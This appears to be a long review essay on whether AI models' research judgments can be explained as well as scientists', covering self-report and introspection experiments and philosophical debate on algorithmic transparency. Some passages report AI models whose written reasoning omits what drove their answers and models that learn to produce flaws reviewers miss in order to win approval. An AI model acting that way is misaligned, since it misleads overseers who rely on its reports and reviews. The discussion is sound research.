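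Jaffe and Sherburn found the opposite ranking in TasteVal, where the best model outdid the human experts at choosing experiments for a given problem. The model plans each experiment, and a separate program, the same for every model, writes the code, so coding skill doesn't affect the result. A researcher who reaches an expert's score with half the computing counts as having twice the taste. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models on eight tasks and found that this taste multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Because they used only eight tasks, the recent doubling time could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 5 months.

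The tasks are secret so that developers can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from studying how the best model's experiments differ from the experts'. If the model's advantage comes from a habit such as running smaller trials first, someone with the records could describe the habit and test whether a person who adopts it also saves computing time. That would test whether people can learn from the model, even though they can't explain its choices by their own taste because it has overtaken them.

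*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports both patterns in one field. Hall and Myers asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models to propose studies of American politics that paired an important question with a design that could answer it. Doctoral students and language models then compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist and Hall's former adviser, without knowing which were which. Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but from January 2026 they preferred the designs of almost every new leading model. They mostly still found Snyder's questions more valuable.

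The models may be worse at choosing questions, but the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that quality may not be a meaningful concept for such questions, or that people may value a question partly because a person asked it. If graders share no standard, no single grader could explain the choices of a model trained to imitate them all. Training on outcomes wouldn't solve the problem either, because someone would first have to decide which outcome shows that a question was worth asking.

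## Language models' reports on their own choices, compared with people's

When a model chooses differently from every scientist, no scientist's reasons can explain its choice, but we can still ask the model why it made it. Plunkett and colleagues tested whether the answer would be useful by giving models a version of the report test that Morris and colleagues had given people. Adam Morris worked on both studies.

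### Weights that the models learned without seeing them

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, on 50 choices by each of the 100 invented characters, such as Macbeth choosing between flats. The training data did not include the random weights, from -100 to 100, that determined those choices. The weights estimated from the models' own later choices correlated with the characters' weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had largely learned the preferences.

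To collect the reports, the researchers showed a model two options and asked how heavily it was weighting each attribute. They told it not to state its choice, because it might have worked out the weights from that. They asked ten times per character and averaged the answers. The reported weights correlated with the fitted ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and -0.01, so the fine-tuned models had not simply guessed what most people want in a flat.

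The researchers then trained each model to report the weights, using the correct weights for half of the characters, and tested it on the other half. They repeated this with the halves swapped. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

The training also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had instilled. The researchers had the models choose for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying breakfast cereal, using their own assumptions about what each would like. Training in self-report raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense may account for some of this accuracy. A model that assumes everyone likes cheap cereal may choose cheap cereal and report that preference, and an outsider could have guessed the same.

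### The same test on newer models

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3 and Gemma 4, two families of models whose parameters anyone can download. Five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, learned the characters' choices about equally well, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report the new weights. The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models' reports correlated negatively with their fitted weights, and the researchers can only speculate about why.

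Even the largest model learned to report much later than it learned to choose. After 1,000 steps of training, its fitted weights correlated with the characters' weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its fitted weights at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report. The 0.83 is a favourable figure, because the researchers picked the training settings partly by how accurate the reports were. Of the 15 combinations of model size and settings they tried for Gemma 4, only some with the larger model, at 31 billion parameters, produced accurate reports. The others that chose about as well had report correlations of 0.3 or less.

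A language model processes text in a series of layers, and fine-tuning can store a preference in any of them. To find the cause inside the models, Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of fine-tuning one layer at a time. The preferences were stored five or six layers earlier in the model that reported accurately than in the one that did not. The researchers also tested a 40-layer Qwen3 model that had reported badly after they fine-tuned all its layers. Its reports were markedly more accurate when they fine-tuned only the first 10, 15 or 20. They suggest that a preference must be stored early enough for the parts of the model that produce words to use it. If so, a preference stored too late would be a form of tacit knowledge.

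### The figures side by side

Plunkett and colleagues suggest that their trained models are about as accurate as the people in Morris and colleagues' study, for whom they cite a correlation of about 0.80. But the human figure is an average of separate correlations, one for each person, whereas the GPT-4o figures come from pooling every attribute of every character.

Averaging each person's correlation can give a very different answer from pooling everyone's data. Suppose two renters both have fitted weights of 1, 2 and 3 for three attributes. One reports weights of 1, 2 and 3, while the other uses only the top of the scale and reports 7, 8 and 9. Each renter's correlation is 1, so the average is 1, but pooling the six pairs of numbers gives a correlation of 0.26. Morris and colleagues also fitted a single regression to all participants. Its coefficients are more like the models' pooled correlations,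 though the regression allows for differences between people and between attributes.

| Judge and choices | Attributes | Pooled figure | Average of separate correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choosing homes (two studies) | 9 | 0.65 and 0.74 | 0.80 and 0.86 |
| The same, without those who used one attribute | 9 | 0.44 and 0.58 | 0.75 and 0.82 |
| People choosing films | 9 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| The same, without those who used one attribute | 9 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
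| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, instilled preferences | 5 | 0.54 and 0.50 | not given |
| The same, after training in self-report | 5 | 0.74 and 0.75 | not given |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, native preferences | 5 | 0.46 and 0.40 | not given |
| The same, after training in self-report | 5 | 0.71 and 0.70 | not given |
| Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, instilled preferences | 5 | not given | 0.83 |

The rows that exclude people who chose by a single attribute make the fairer comparison, because the invented characters nearly always cared about several attributes. In the pooled figures, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were about as accurate as these people before any training in self-report and more accurate after it, though the people had no such training.

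Some of the other differences favour people and others favour the models. The people reported their own preferences, formed over years, and had just made 100 choices that they could partly remember. The models reported preferences learned from examples and could not see any earlier choice. However, the researchers averaged ten reports per character from GPT-4o and 24 from Qwen3, which cancels some random error, but asked each person only once. A person can also score well on nine attributes by knowing which ones she ignored. Morris and colleagues checked this by dropping the attributes that participants said they had hardly used, and the average correlations stayed at 0.75, 0.80 and 0.51.

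The outsiders also differed in what they had seen. People who had studied another person's 100 choices could report that person's weights fairly well, but less well than the chooser could. The untuned models had seen none of the fine-tuned models' choices, so they resemble Nisbett and Wilson's observers, who guessed from a bare description. A second model that studied the first model's choices would be a closer match to the people who studied another person's choices.

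### Whether a model explains itself better than another model can

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained different models to explain the same model. In one task, this target model answered a multiple-choice question that ended with a hint, such as "Hint: B". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what. The researchers could check the prediction by running the target model without the hint. Qwen3-8B, trained to explain itself, got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% without the training. Llama-3.1-8B, another company's model of similar size, got 58.1% after being trained to explain Qwen3-8B.

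Li and colleagues use "self" loosely, because they fine-tuned a copy of the model and left the original unchanged. Close relatives of the model also did about as well as the copy. In another task, explainers described what kind of text triggers a particular pattern of activity inside Llama-3.1-8B. A copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100, the earlier Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. A Llama model with nearly nine times as many parameters scored at most 74.1. When the model being explained was Google's Gemma-2-9B, a version that Google had trained further to follow instructions beat the copy by 57.1 to 43.5. The advantage seems to depend on how similar the two models are internally, and a model isn't always the best at explaining itself.

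Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked a question closer to the prediction test. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, descriptions of patients, employees and moral dilemmas. Each model gave a verdict, such as that a patient has heart disease, and explained it. Other models then predicted its verdict on a similar case that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The gain from an explanation is the share of the predictors' missing accuracy that it recovers. For example, a rise from 70% to 79% recovers 9 of the 30 missing points, a gain of 30%. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

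To see how much of this required self-knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same verdict. The models' own explanations produced gains 1.7 to 4.3 points larger, depending on the family. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another family's, so an outsider's explanation provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The predictors were also language models, so the experiment does not show how much a person would learn from the explanations.

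Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue and kill four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The gain from explanations was smallest for the moral dilemmas, at 6.0%, and largest for predicting diabetes, at 42.8%. If choosing between research proposals is more like weighing values than diagnosing diabetes, explanations may help less in predicting those choices.

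Other experiments found that models had no advantage when reporting on themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a study by Song and others in which models tried to infer their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are. They did no better than when they inferred another model's.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined two kinds of experiment that seemed to show models observing their own internal activity. In the first, models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from that activity. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the input predicted the labels just as well. In the second, Claude models sometimes noticed when researchers planted a concept in their internal activity. Singh and colleagues gave four open models a similar task and added trials in which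 only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The models often mistook these trials for ones with a planted concept, so they may only have detected that something was unusual.

Singh and colleagues accept that Plunkett and colleagues controlled well for guessing, but both groups note that fine-tuning may have stored a description of each character's preferences alongside the habit of choosing by them. The model would then recall the description without observing its decision. An accurate description is useful to a listener whatever its source, but a stored description can fail to match the model's choices, as happened when Qwen3 had learned to choose but still gave poor reports.

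A model's written reasoning can also omit what drove its answer, according to earlier studies cited in *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's own tests, the final answers of nine of eleven leading models acknowledged a user's suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed the answer.

### The missing experiment on research taste

None of these studies tests research taste or compares scientists with an outcome-trained model. Plunkett and colleagues trained their models on the choices of invented characters, which makes them closer to imitation-trained models. But the training would have been identical if each label had recorded which flat sold for more and prices had followed the same weighted sum. An outcome-trained model can therefore probably learn to report its weights if it has learned a weighted sum of a few attributes that have names.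 Research results and citation counts may depend on something more complicated.

A study could give the report test to both scientists and a model by recruiting 40 scientists from one field and fine-tuning a model on the outcomes of earlier work in that field. Each scientist and the model would choose one pitch from each of the same 100 pairs, using short pitches like those in the journal-rank study. At about 135 words a pitch, the full set would be 27,000 words, which takes about two hours to read. The pitches would have to describe work that the model had not seen in training and whose outcome the scientists did not know.

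The experimenters would not mention explanations until the judges had finished choosing, since asking for reasons can change the choices. Independent raters would score each pitch on about nine factors, including some that scientists readily cite, such as importance and feasibility, and some they might not admit to, such as a fashionable topic. Each judge would then rate how much each factor had mattered, on the same scale and without training in self-report. The model would answer once in a new session and once with its choices in view, because scientists can remember some of theirs. A second version of the model could first practise on invented characters, which improved GPT-4o's reports on its native preferences.

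Each judge would also need observers to study its 100 choices and report the weights they think it used. Another microbiologist would do this for the microbiologist, and both a scientist and a different language model would do it for the model. The researchers would fit weights to the scientists' and models' choices by the same method, allowing for shortcuts as Morris and colleagues did, and publish both pooled and separate correlations. Weeks later, they would repeat some pairs in reverse order to check how stable the choices are.

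The correlations would mean little without a measure of how well the nine factors predict each judge's choices. If the weights reported by the microbiologist and the model both had a correlation of 0.8 with their actual weights, the two reports would be equally accurate about the weights. But if weights on the nine factors predicted 85% of her choices on new pairs and only 60% of the model's, where guessing would get 50%, her report would explain most of what she does, while the model's would leave most of its judgment unexplained.

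The fine-tuned models, the pitches and 48 editors' ratings already exist from research that trained models on journal rank. Someone would still have to ask the editors and the models how they decided. Each editor rated only eight pitches, far too few to fit nine weights, so the editors would also have to judge many more.

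## Whether the gap is one of kind or of degree

Nobody has put scientists and an outcome-trained model through the same tests, but philosophers have debated a similar comparison for decisions about parole, loans and medical diagnosis. They ask whether people may demand more transparency from an algorithm than from a human decision-maker. Opponents call the extra demand a double standard, partly because they believe human decisions are just as opaque.

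### The case for degree

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) point out that a person who gives reasons for a decision has not described the mental process behind it. They apply this even to judges, who reason under tighter rules than almost anyone else. A judge may settle on the fair outcome and then look for a precedent that supports it, and appeal courts rarely overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was credible. A sentencing judge may say how much weight she gave each factor, but her reasons don't show how she arrived at the weights. Grant reviewers are in much the same position when they combine their criterion scores consistently but cannot explain the scores themselves.

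Zerilli and colleagues borrow three levels of explanation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can explain behaviour by physics, by how a thing is designed, or by the beliefs and desires that it makes sense to attribute to it. Suppose Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. Anyone who asked why she stayed in would want those reasons, and would find a list of her brain states useless. Zerilli and colleagues argue that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires are enough for human decisions and should be enough for algorithms, which can already supply something similar. For example, an insurer's program could tell a driver that he would have qualified for the cheapest tier if he had done no more than 10% of his driving at night.

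Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, disputes the conclusion that human decisions are no more transparent than algorithmic ones. He argues that the evidence for it shows that people are often mistaken about their reasons, but not that they are never more transparent than an algorithm. Later experiments support him, since people who had just chosen between homes accurately reported how much weight they had given to different considerations. The claim of equal opacity fits better with the earlier step of reading a proposal and deciding how important it is.

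Researchers can also test a network in ways they cannot test a scientist, because they can copy it, rerun it on altered inputs and look inside it. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) lists several such tests. Developers can mask the features that an explanation names and see whether performance falls, change one feature and watch the output, or retrain the model without a feature and compare the two versions. Someone who suspects that a hospital's name swayed a model's verdict on the relapse proposal can delete the name and run the model again. The microbiologist cannot repeat her review this way, because she has already read the name. Showing the altered proposal to other reviewers would provide evidence about reviewers in general, but not about her.

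These tests provide evidence for the report test because they show what caused a choice, but they don't guarantee that anyone can put the cause into words a listener could use.

### Reasons to ask more of algorithms

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, give two arguments for the double standard, one of which concerns responsibility. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle and the stability system pushed the nose down. Investigators needed to know that the design relied on a single sensor, not just that the system "believed" the plane was climbing. Human behaviour sometimes calls for the same kind of explanation, for example when a man shouts insults because of a neurological disorder rather than a wish to insult people. But scientists can seldom trace an ordinary decision to the wiring of a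 brain, whereas engineers can often trace an algorithm's output to its design and change that design. Günther and Kasirzadeh infer that people are more responsible for what algorithms decide and should by default hold algorithms to a higher standard.

This argument is about what to demand, and it assumes that algorithms are easier to examine than people. It also applies to imitation, because training a model on the microbiologist's record is as much a design choice as training it on journal rank. An explanation of that choice can be short and useful. If a model marks down every pitch about hotels, it helps to know that its training data put tourism journals in the lowest tier.

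The other argument is about networks that nobody can describe in terms of beliefs and reasons, which Günther and Kasirzadeh call proper black boxes. They imagine a network that recognises dogs in pictures, and suppose that it relies on this quantity, where each *x* is the colour value of one pixel:

*x*₁⁷ × (1/*x*₂³) × *x*₄ × ∛*x*₅

Someone might establish that a network trained to recognize dogs would have changed its verdict on one picture if the second pixel had been blue. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to the color of that pixel, and on the next picture the pixel may make no difference. The explanation would then be true of the first picture but wouldn't help anyone predict the network's verdicts on others.

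This argument comes closest to showing a difference in kind, but it does not separate outcome training from imitation. Developers usually train such networks on pictures that people have labelled, so the dog network resembles an imitation-trained judge at least as much as an outcome-trained one. Human perception is also impossible to put into words at a low enough level, since nobody has a word for each combination of signals by which the microbiologist recognises a cell. People can describe her seeing at a higher level, and it is an open question whether any particular network has a higher level that people could describe. Günther and Kasirzadeh call these networks ineliminably opaque, but they also make the more defensible claim that the double standard is unavoidable while people wait for better methods of explanation.

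Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that algorithms are at least as transparent as people but denies that this settles what to demand of them. He argues that human opacity is stable, much the same from person to person, and safe. Whatever goes on unseen in a person's mind will not lead him to turn the universe into paper clips, as in the stock example of a powerful machine that follows an instruction too literally. Hill also worries that algorithms might find new ways of discriminating and of hiding it, whereas people are racist in predictable ways. He adds that if new kinds of humans appeared as quickly as new AI systems do, with equally varied upbringings, nobody should entrust decisions to them either.

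The difference Hill describes concerns trust and is, as he says, one of degree. It is less clear for research taste than for the end of the world, because reviewers vary a great deal, but their mistakes are of familiar kinds. A colleague knows that the microbiologist may underrate an engineering project and can watch for it. Training a model to copy her choices would probably make its mistakes more like hers on proposals similar to those in her record. It would not guarantee this on other proposals, as with the copy that learned to pick whichever abstract mentioned patients.

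In his 2024 paper, Peters treats trust as a matter of degree as well. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen holds that science depends on trust between people who can take responsibility for their methods, and that nobody can take responsibility for an opaque system. Peters replies that scientists' minds are opaque too, so her requirement would mean that no scientist deserves trust. He describes a radiologist who supports a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by pointing to plaques on the scan, her training and her record of accurate diagnoses. A scientist judging research proposals can point to features of a proposal and to her training, but she has little record because few of her choices have had a clear result. An outcome-trained model can have a record on a thousand past pairs, which is a reason to trust its accuracy on similar pairs but doesn't explain any of its choices.

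### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

In his 2022 paper, Peters makes a stronger argument for a human advantage. When the microbiologist tells her colleague that she goes by the benefit to patients, she describes her choice and also commits herself. If next month she backs a gadget with no clinical use, he will call her inconsistent. To avoid this, she tends to choose in line with what she said. So her statement may become true even if it was false when she made it.

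Peters finds support in later experiments on choice blindness. People who explained why they preferred a face they had actually rejected later chose that face when they saw the pair again. In a study of political opinions, Strandberg and others gave people false feedback about their own answers. Those who argued for the false answer were especially likely to hold that view a week later.

He contrasts this with programs that explain an opaque system by fitting a simpler model to its outputs. Suppose a system predicts from ethnicity which prisoners will reoffend, and in the records ethnicity is correlated with age. The explanation program may output age as the explanation. That explanation will often give the right forecast, but it is false, and it will stay false until a programmer corrects it because the explanation program has no influence on the system it describes. By contrast, a person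 who gave age as their reason might start basing their decisions on age. Peters adds that giving the explanation control would defeat the purpose, since an explanation that determined every output would make the complicated system redundant.

Peters thinks that stated reasons bind people most where others check their consistency, as in medicine and the courts. They may bind scientists less in matters of research taste. Peters argues that people must usually live up to their reasons, because others seldom accuse them of inconsistency, but accusations are also rare where nobody keeps track. A grant reviewer seldom explains herself to the same people twice, and many NIH reviewers who changed their verdict left their recorded reasons as they were. Stated reasons also bind only later choices, so they make the microbiologist's next choice easier to predict without making her account of the last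 one true. Keeping to them may even make her choices worse. Students who analysed why they liked a jam ended up further from the experts' ratings, which suggests that a scientist who keeps to the reasons she can state may become easier to explain but worse at choosing. Peters describes the same tradeoff for machines.

Training models in self-report also closes the gap. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make their reports fit their choices, whereas Peters's speakers make their choices fit their reports. Either works for a listener who only wants to predict the next choice. But if the judge later changes, a person who feels bound by her reason has a motive to resist the change or announce it, and nothing in self-report training gives a model either motive.

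Other kinds of training come closer to what Peters describes. The reasoning model in the journal-rank study earned its reward only if its verdict matched the tier that its own argument pointed to. This ties the verdict to the reasons within one answer, but the reward did not depend on whether the reasons given for one pitch still held for the next. A developer could go further by having a model state its policy once, then showing it that statement during later choices and penalising choices that break it. The formula that Fan and colleagues fitted to their seven researchers is completely bound by its weights and rules, because they produce its choices.

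So Peters identified a real difference between people and the explanation programs of 2022, but it is a difference in design, and he wrote only that such programs "currently" cannot alter the systems they explain. The microbiologist does still seem to differ in that she keeps to her reasons partly because she cares what her colleague thinks of her. That may matter to someone deciding whom to hold responsible, but it doesn't affect how well her reasons predict her choices.

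### Shared practice, unfamiliar concepts and hidden errors

Collins's idea that some knowledge belongs to a community suggests another possible difference in kind. A short explanation works because the listener already shares most of the speaker's judgments. Another microbiologist may need to hear only "They already have the samples," but an accountant would need much more explanation. If a model were permanently outside the community, its explanations could never rely on those shared judgments.

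But the boundary is not sharp. A mathematician is also outside microbiology, but can move part of the way in by talking to microbiologists for a year. A model trained on the field's papers has moved part of the way in by reading, though it misses what researchers say only in conversation. Imitation training brings it no closer than training on journal rank does, because both methods use labels that come from members of the community and neither involves taking part in it.

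Shared practice also matters for trust. Peters argues that a doctor's intuition often began as conscious reasoning that her profession had tested, even if she has since forgotten the reasons. A network, by contrast, finds its correlations by itself. This history gives patients some reason to trust the doctor's intuition when she can't explain it, though Peters acknowledges that professionals absorb prejudices in the same way. Patients would have the same reason to trust a model trained to copy the doctor's choices only to the extent that it had learned to choose as she does.

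Carter warns in *The Legibility Problem* that AI systems may express scientific knowledge in concepts that do not map onto human ones, which would make it hard to explain. His example is chess, where the best engines often play moves that grandmasters cannot fully understand. Players trust the engines anyway because the engines win. They also study the engines' lines, and today's top grandmasters are stronger than those of any earlier generation. Carter calls legibility a matter of degree.

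An unfamiliar concept creates a difference in kind only if people could not learn it. Scientists have learned many concepts that their predecessors lacked, such as microbes too small to see and the probability waves of quantum mechanics. The number of concepts is a more serious obstacle than their strangeness. If a model's taste depended on 50,000 of them, each learnable in a day, nobody could learn them all in a lifetime, so nobody could understand a complete explanation. A partial one might still improve a listener's forecasts. Nobody has shown that a model of research taste works like this, and outperforming people would not prove it, since Goldberg's copies outperformed the clinical psychologists using 11 weights and no new concepts.

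If a model imitates the microbiologist well enough to agree with her on nearly every pair of proposals, her colleague can describe its choices in her terms and predict them well, whatever concepts it uses internally. His description would pass the prediction test but might fail the report test. He has no reason to expect it to pass even the prediction test on proposals unlike those in her record.

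In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss AI agents that do research on making AI safe. They argue that some research tasks, including deciding which research directions are worth pursuing, have no clear criteria for success and that people make systematic errors in judging them. They warn that a model trained on human approval of such work will keep the mistakes that reviewers overlook.

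Suppose a model produces 100 flawed proposals for clinical studies. Half contain an arithmetic error, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and half recruit patients in a biased way, which they catch 30% of the time. Reviewers will approve 5 proposals with arithmetic errors and 35 with biased recruitment. If training then makes the model's flaws follow those proportions, about 98% of the flawed proposals that reviewers approve in the next round will have biased recruitment. The model produces more of what reviewers approve, without intending to deceive anyone.

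This is mainly a problem of trust, because reviewers would miss the bias however well they understood why the model liked the study. It becomes a problem of explanation if reviewers also reward the reasons, since the model will then learn to write reasons that satisfy them. The effect depends on the training signal in a way that cuts across the usual contrast between imitation and outcomes:

- A model trained on ratings, citations or journal rank is fully exposed, because its signal is other people's approval.
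- A model trained on measured results is exposed much less, because a biased study tends to fail when someone tests its conclusion properly. If the measurement has a flaw of its own, the model may learn to exploit that instead.
- A model trained to reproduce the microbiologist's choices copies her errors but has no incentive to find new ones that reviewers miss.

Scientists are also under pressure to optimise for approval. An applicant whose salary depends on grants learns what review panels approve. But she may submit only a few applications a year, while a model can go through thousands of rounds of feedback in a day. Bowkis and colleagues therefore claim that AI systems optimise for approval more than people do, which is a difference of degree.

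They also expect AI research to contain "alien mistakes", which a person would be unlikely to make. Their example is an agent that tests whether another model is secretly scheming and names the file in a way that gives the test away. Reviewers could easily correct such a mistake, but they don't look for it. Like Hill's worry, this one concerns trust. Imitation training should make such mistakes rarer, but only in situations that the copied scientist has met.

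### Whether scientists are outcome-trained too

Outcomes presumably shape human taste too, although the contrast between imitated and outcome-trained taste suggests otherwise. The microbiologist has watched projects fail, had papers rejected and seen colleagues become famous for ideas she had dismissed, and some of these outcomes probably changed how she chooses.

Bowkis and colleagues describe something similar for whole fields. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. An 1887 experiment by Michelson and Morley, followed in 1905 by Einstein's special relativity, led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that science corrects its errors of judgment by repeated trial. This works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology.

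Careers may also train scientists' taste on outcomes, though more slowly. Scientists whose projects succeed get more funding and more students, and the students copy their taste. A way of choosing projects could spread through a field like this without anyone knowing why it works, much as training a model reinforces whatever produces the right answer. A habit that attracts funding but leads to few discoveries could spread the same way. This argument is based on how careers work, and testing it would take data on which projects students choose after they leave the lab.

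People and models differ in how much they learn from each outcome. Tong and colleagues' judge trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs of papers, each labeled only with which paper had more citations. The microbiologist might see 30 projects through to the end, but when one fails she usually finds out something about why, such as that the cells were contaminated or half the patients dropped out. She can give that as a reason next time. Such reasons are less reliable than they look, because knowing the result can change what a scientist remembers about her choice, as may have happened to Krebs. A developer could give a model the same kind of information by training it on reports of why projects failed, so this difference too is one of degree.

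If human taste comes partly from outcomes, a faithful copy of the microbiologist includes habits she learned from successes and failures and may never have put into words. The chick sexers also learned from outcomes, and they could not state the rule that most of their decisions followed until someone asked in the right way. A model trained to imitate a judge like that indirectly learns from outcomes too.

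### The four tests

At least one outcome-trained judge can already pass all four tests. Goldberg's "best possible weights" are outcome-trained because they came from the patients' diagnoses, not from any psychologist's opinion. Anyone can write down the 11 numbers, and they are exactly what drives the forecasts. A listener can use them to work out the next forecast by hand, and a novice given the weights and the test scores will judge every patient as the formula does. If someone shows that a score is wrong, correcting it changes the forecast by the weight times the correction, and an irrelevant objection does not change it.

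Learning from outcomes therefore does not make a judge impossible to explain, which refutes the strongest version of the claim. But the formula was given its scores, while a language model has to work from the text of a proposal. The remaining question is whether a neural network's judgments can be explained, and the answer differs between tests.

On the report test, the gap is one of degree, and it is not clear whether people or models do better. People reported the weights behind their choices of homes with partial accuracy, and so did models with instilled preferences. The models' training would have been the same if their labels had recorded outcomes that followed the same weights. Both results cover only attributes that the experimenters had named, and neither people nor models have had to report on features of a research proposal that nobody had listed for them.

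The prediction test points the same way, but the evidence is weaker. Models' explanations of their verdicts have helped other models predict the next verdict, so some networks' explanations carry usable information. No one has measured whether they carry more than a scientist's would. In 2022 Peters knew of no study that compared the predictive accuracy of human and AI explanations, and Mayne and colleagues later compared models only with other models. If taste models resemble Günther and Kasirzadeh's dog network, they would differ in kind from scientists on this test. To establish that, someone would have to show why no explanation could help predict their verdicts.

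Nobody has measured the gap on the teaching test. Novices have learned to sex chicks, and nurses to look for signs of infection, from verbal instructions, but those skills are narrower than research taste. The patterns that Gong and colleagues extracted from researchers' decisions helped a model, but nobody gave them to a doctoral student. Chess players learn from neural networks mostly by studying the engines' moves, which is closer to training on examples than to understanding an explanation.

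The gap on the correction test is also unmeasured, although an experimenter can run this test more cleanly on a model than on a person. A model that answers with a single word gives no reason to refute, but a developer can train it to write one. The evidence on scientists comes mainly from the TASTE discussions, which included no deliberately unsound objections. If Peters is right, scientists should do better on this test when their colleagues are watching.
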